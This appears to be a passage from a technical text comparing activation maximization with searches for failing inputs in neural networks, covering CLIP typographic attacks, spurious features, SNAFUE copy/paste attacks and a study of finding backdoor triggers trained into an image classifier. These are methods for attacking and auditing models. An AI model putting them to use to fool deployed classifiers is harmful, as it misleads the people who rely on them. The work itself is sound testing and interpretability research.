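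Other recent methods use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. One approach, DiffExplainer, searches for a text prompt that makes such a model produce strongly activating images. It works best for things that words can describe. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use the unit's activation to guide the generation directly. Their method doesn't look for a single maximum. It tries to draw images with a probability proportional to:

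*p*(*x*) × exp(β*s*(*x*))

Here *p*(*x*) is how common the image *x* is among natural images, and β sets how strongly activation counts. The table applies the formula to three invented groups of images, with β = 1.

| Kind of image | Share of natural images | Activation | Share of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 90% | 0 | 21% |
| Moderately activating | 9% | 3 | 43% |
| Strongly activating | 1% | 5 | 35% |

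A search for the maximum would show only the last group. This method also shows the moderate responses, and shows them more often because they are more common.

Zhou and colleagues compared the three kinds of synthesized image on 100 features from the vision model DINOv3, after adjusting each method to reach similar activations. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had produced it. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. Two AI models also rated it highest. The study is small, the ratings don't measure whether people can predict a feature's response, and the raters didn't judge dataset examples. The new method is slower than MACO and needs more memory.

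Researchers often use text that strongly activates a language model's neurons and features to write descriptions of them, commonly with another language model. Taking this text from a dataset avoids the search over tokens and ensures that it reads naturally. A description based only on the strongest passages can still miss moderate responses, so it may be accurate for those passages but wrong for most of the text that activates the unit.

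## Searching for failures compared with searching for strong activations

A search for failing inputs and activation maximization can use almost the same program. Both change an input in small steps to raise a score, and both can follow the network's gradient. They differ in what the score measures and in what a tester can conclude from the final input.

| | Search for failures | Activation maximization |
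|---|---|---|
| What it maximizes | The lead of a wrong answer over the right one, or the disagreement between networks | The activation of one unit, minus a penalty for unnatural inputs |
| Where it starts | A seed with a known or agreed answer | Usually random noise or a plain gray image |
| What limits the input | It must stay valid and still have a known right answer | It must look natural enough for people to interpret |
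| What ends it | A wrong answer, a coverage target or a time limit | The activation stops rising or the steps run out |
| Whether it needs an oracle | Yes | No |
| What the result supports | The network fails on this input | The unit may detect what the input shows |

A valid failing input proves that a failure exists, however the tester found it, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once. But the input doesn't explain the failure. DeepXplore's darkened road image shows that a steering network turned into the guardrail, but it doesn't show what in the image the network responded to.

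A maximizing input proves only that the unit can reach a certain activation. It suggests what the unit detects, though this is uncertain, as with all such visualizations. It doesn't show that the network behaves incorrectly, because the search never compares the network's output with the correct answer.

DeepXplore combines both objectives in one score, which adds the activation of an uncovered neuron to the disagreement between networks. Pei and colleagues included both because they expected that high coverage alone might not produce many errors. But the tool discards what the search could reveal about the neuron. It picks an uncovered neuron at random at every step, so it may not keep raising the same neuron's activation for long. Afterwards it records only which neurons have passed the threshold, not what change to the image activated a neuron or whether that neuron contributed to the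 disagreement.

### A network with two neurons

A small invented network shows how the results of the two searches differ. Its inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, lie between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" when their sum exceeds 0.5. The network computes:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

It answers "yes" when *y* exceeds 0.5.

| Input | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* | Network's answer | Right answer |
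|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5), first test | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| (0.6, 0.3), second test | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| (1, 1), maximizes *h*₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 0), maximizes *h*₂ | 1 | 1 | −1 | No | Yes |

With a threshold of 0.25, the first test covers both neurons. The second test fails but adds no coverage, so a tester who stopped at 100 percent coverage would have missed the failure.

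A gradient search for failures that starts from the first test quickly finds one. Raising *x*₁ and lowering *x*₂, each by 0.03, gives (0.93, 0.47), for which *y* is 0.48 and the network wrongly answers "no". The tester now has two failing inputs but little idea what they have in common.

Maximizing *h*₁ gives an input that the network answers correctly. Maximizing *h*₂ gives (1, 0), which suggests that *h*₂ measures how far *x*₁ exceeds *x*₂. The right answer depends only on the sum, so this difference shouldn't matter, yet the network subtracts it twice. That subtraction explains the failures and can be used to predict others. If the sum is 0.9, the network should fail once *x*₁ exceeds *x*₂ by 0.2 or more. The input (0.5, 0.4) gives *y* = 0.7, which is right, and (0.6, 0.3) fails. The swapped input (0.3, 0.6) gives 0.9, which is right again.

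The tester couldn't have learned all this from the maximizing input alone. A unit that computed *x*₁ × (1 − *x*₂) would also respond most strongly to (1, 0), so the tester needed other inputs to tell the two units apart. To recognize (1, 0) as a failure, the tester also needed the right answer, which the maximization didn't use.

A unit can cause failures on other inputs even when the network gives the right output for the input that maximizes the unit. If the network subtracted 0.2*h*₂ instead of 2*h*₂, the input (1, 0) would give 0.8, which is right, but (0.6, 0) would give 0.48, which is wrong.

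Both searches also depend on where they start. At (0.3, 0.9), *h*₂ and its gradient are both 0, so activation maximization has no direction to follow. A gradient search for failures starting there lowers both inputs, but the network doesn't output "no" until their sum has dropped to 0.5, where "no" is correct.

The example is much easier to understand than a real network because *h*₂ was built so that its two weights show what it does, and it affects the answer through a single subtraction. A real neuron may combine hundreds of activations, respond to several unrelated things and affect the answer only through many later neurons. The failures here also fill exactly a quarter of the input space, so a tester picking inputs at random would find one in four tries on average. The example shows that understanding a unit can explain and predict failures, but not that studying units is an efficient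 way to find them.

### Predicting failures from a unit's description

In a real network, the tester can likewise describe what a unit responds to, find an answer that the unit supports for a bad reason, and construct inputs on which the network should therefore fail.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) used activation maximization and dataset examples to describe neurons in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, gives the example of a neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the written characters "$$$". By activating this neuron, the team made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten words often fooled CLIP too.

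The team had an explanation before it found the failures. According to the paper's contribution notes, Alec Radford proposed attacks with written text after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images, and Chelsea Voss then confirmed that the attacks worked. But the method can predict failures only for concepts that researchers can locate in the network. For example, the team found no neuron for San Francisco, even though CLIP often recognized photographs of the city.

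Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons with logical formulas instead of synthesized images. For a network that recognizes scenes, they marked the parts of labeled images where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They then searched for the combination of labels that best matched those parts, such as "water or river, but not blue".

One neuron that supported the answer "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, the network and several others changed their answers to "grotto". Another neuron supported "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", though only in the network they had studied.

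They did the same with a network that judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron responded to "nobody" in the second sentence and made the answer "contradiction" more likely. In one example, the first sentence described three women preparing a meal, and the second was "The ladies are cooking". They changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which doesn't contradict the first, but the network answered "contradiction".

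These are selected examples, and Mu and Andreas don't report how often such predictions succeed. The formulas for the image network also fit loosely. The measure of fit is the number of places where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where either is the case. With up to ten labels per formula, the average was 0.099. For a neuron that is active in 100 places and a formula that is true in 100, that score means only about 18 places overlap.

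A neuron can also be easy to describe without helping the network answer correctly. Accuracy tended to be higher when well-described neurons were active in the image network (a correlation of 0.31), but lower in the sentence network (−0.60), because a neuron that follows a simple rule about words is probably using a shortcut. For tasks like the sentence task, inputs that activate the most easily described neurons may be a good place to look for failures.

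### How often the predictions come true

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, automated the whole process and measured its success rate. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, for example, their method works as follows:

1. It selects 100 neurons that strongly affect the choice between "dog" and "deer".
2. It approximates each neuron's effect on CLIP's output as a weighted sum of common words. This is possible because CLIP represents images and text in the same space.
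3. It selects 25 words that these neurons associate with "deer", leaving out synonyms of "deer".
4. A language model writes descriptions of scenes that contain a dog and some of these words, but nothing related to deer.
5. An image generator makes 100 pictures from ten of the descriptions.

The researchers removed pictures that showed a deer or lacked a dog, and repeated each experiment three times. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP misclassified. The "similar words" method uses the words that CLIP places closest to the difference between the two classes, instead of using the neurons.

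| Object shown → wrong answer | Random neurons | Similar words | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Most of the predictions were wrong, since at least 77 of every 100 pictures didn't fool CLIP. But the selected neurons produced at least five times as many failures as random ones, so the descriptions carried information about where CLIP fails. In the harder comparison with similar words, the advantage for birds and frogs was small relative to the variation between runs.

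A prediction can fail even if the neuron's description was right. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that the language model can leave out important words and the image generator can leave out objects. Other neurons can also counteract the one the picture was meant to activate.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) identifies two ways that descriptions of neurons can be wrong. A description can be too generic, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs. A tester who relied on it might add a cat to a picture and expect a failure that doesn't happen. A description can also be too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. Predictions based on it may be correct, but they miss the failures that other cats would cause.

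*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) addresses such errors by checking whether the described concept strongly activates the neuron. Its descriptions passed this check about 1.5 times as often as those from the best earlier method. The tester must check separately whether activating the neuron changes the network's answer.

### Bird feeders without birds

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) combined activation maximization with a search for real failures on a much larger scale. They looked for objects that often appear alongside a class in ImageNet's training photographs and that a network has learned to treat as evidence for that class.

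Their units were components, which are weighted combinations of neurons in the last hidden layer. For each class, the components capture the main ways in which its training photographs differ from one another. The network's raw output for a class is then a simple sum:

raw output = constant + α₁ + α₂ + …

Here each α is one component's contribution. Neuhaus and colleagues maximized these contributions one at a time, starting from a gray image and taking 200 steps. They used a network trained to resist adversarial examples because the same procedure would have produced noise on an ordinary network.

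A person then looked at ten of the synthesized images for each class, together with training photographs and heatmaps. One image for "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder and no bird, yet the network confidently classified it as a hummingbird. This maximizing input was evidence of a failure, but only because a person had judged what it showed. Checking all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 such features remained, in 233 classes.

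The image a search starts from affects how strong its evidence is. In the earlier *Salient ImageNet* (2021), the search changed a photograph to increase a neuron's activation, which can clarify what the neuron responds to in that photograph. But if the photograph already shows a feeder, making the feeder more prominent is weaker evidence that the neuron responds to feeders than producing one from a gray image.

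Neuhaus and colleagues then tested their predictions on real photographs. They sorted 9 million photographs by how strongly each activated a component and looked for ones that showed only the misleading object. For "freight car", the misleading object was graffiti. Of the 625 highest-ranked photographs that the first network labeled "freight car", 179 contained no freight car, but three other networks gave them the same label. Some photographs of feeders with bees on them were labeled "hummingbird", although "bee" was one of the available answers.

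They collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features and tested many more networks, scoring how well each network's confidence separates these photographs from ones that really show the class. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The network used for the search averaged 0.630. Three stronger networks trained only on the standard 1,000 classes scored 0.803 to 0.882, and four first trained on a larger set of classes scored 0.893 to 0.921. The problem therefore extends beyond the network in which they found it.

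These scores probably exaggerate how often a feeder alone causes the mistake, because the team kept only photographs that at least two of four networks had misclassified. The collection is good evidence that the predicted failures exist, but it can't show what share of all feeder photographs the networks would misclassify.

The team also tested the explanation by removing the positive contributions of the misleading components. For example, suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder has a raw output of 5 for "hummingbird" and 4 for "bee", and the feeder component contributes 3 to the "hummingbird" output. Without that contribution, "hummingbird" drops to 2 and the network classifies the photograph as a bee. Removing these contributions raised the first network's average score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. The improvement is stronger evidence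 that the components caused the mistakes than the failing photographs are on their own.

### Predicting failures from learned features

Learned features can also help predict which existing inputs a model will get wrong, which is easier than constructing new inputs that cause failures. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small with a task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. The most informative feature from a sparse autoencoder predicted failure with a score of 0.839, where 0.5 is chance. The best 100 features reached 0.927, and all 24,576 reached 0.933.

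But the paper concludes that the model's ordinary activations already contained this information, much of it about particular words. The prediction was possible without the features, but they made it easier to explain.

Researchers have begun to apply the approach to other kinds of model. *FailSAE* (2026) reports accurate predictions for models that combine images and text, and compares the concepts active in right and wrong answers. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for features linked to success or failure in 500 recorded attempts by models that control robots. Neither method replaces testing new inputs, because a feature may be active during failures without causing them, as in the experiments with Gemma models.

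### From failures back to an explanation

A tester can also find failures first and then look for what they have in common. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) describes a manual version of this. The researchers synthesized image patches that made a classifier give a chosen wrong answer, looked for real objects that the patches resembled, and pasted photographs of those objects into other pictures to test whether they caused the same error. For one pair of classes, Indian and African elephants, they found no evidence that activation maximization would have suggested useful objects.

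Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this with a tool called SNAFUE. It uses activations to find natural images that resemble the synthesized patches from the network's point of view:

1. SNAFUE synthesizes ten patches that make pictures of one class look like another class to the network.
2. It records the activations that these patches and 265,457 natural images produce in the last hidden layer.
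3. It selects the 300 natural images with the most similar activations, leaving out any for which the intended wrong answer is already among the network's ten likeliest.
4. It pastes each of these into 50 pictures of the first class and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the wrong answer.

The results are often easy to describe. For instance, pasting pictures of cats onto envelopes tended to make the network classify the envelopes as cartons. Ten successful patches that all show cats suggest this pattern, which a single misclassified envelope wouldn't reveal, and a person can then test it with new pictures.

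SNAFUE reproduced all nine earlier examples of such attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the team knew of. In a larger test on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, 6.9 percent of the 50,000 selected images worked at least half the time, compared with 10.4 percent of patches cut from pictures of the wrong class itself, which should be very effective. The method was much weaker when the classes had little in common. Of 1,000 images chosen to make a classifier mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one worked at least half the time.

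### Which search helps people find a known fault

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared both kinds of search on 12 backdoors they had trained into an image classifier. The triggers were four patches, four visual styles and four natural objects. For example, a fork in the image was meant to make the classifier answer "cicada".

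Nine methods each produced images meant to reveal the trigger, and 100 people per method tried to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. The best methods on average were SNAFUE, two other searches for patches that cause a chosen wrong answer, and one version of activation maximization applied to the output unit for the wrong answer. No single method helped people identify the triggers more than half the time, and none worked for the visual styles.

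Casper and colleagues also applied activation maximization to neurons inside the network, but people learned less from these images than from images of the output unit. This was despite choosing the ten neurons that most increased the output for the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that this happened because several neurons together usually detect a trigger, and because images of individual neurons include many things unrelated to it.

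The success with output units fits the comparison between the two searches, because people have a standard for judging the images. An image that maximizes the "cicada" output shows what the network classifies as a cicada. People already know what a cicada looks like, so they can recognize the mistake if the image contains a fork. They have no such standard for an inner neuron, so they must also work out how the neuron affects the network's output.

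The inserted faults were probably easier to find than natural ones, because this kind of training creates a strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer. People also chose from a short list that included the right trigger. A tester examining an unfamiliar network has no such list and doesn't know whether the network contains this kind of fault.
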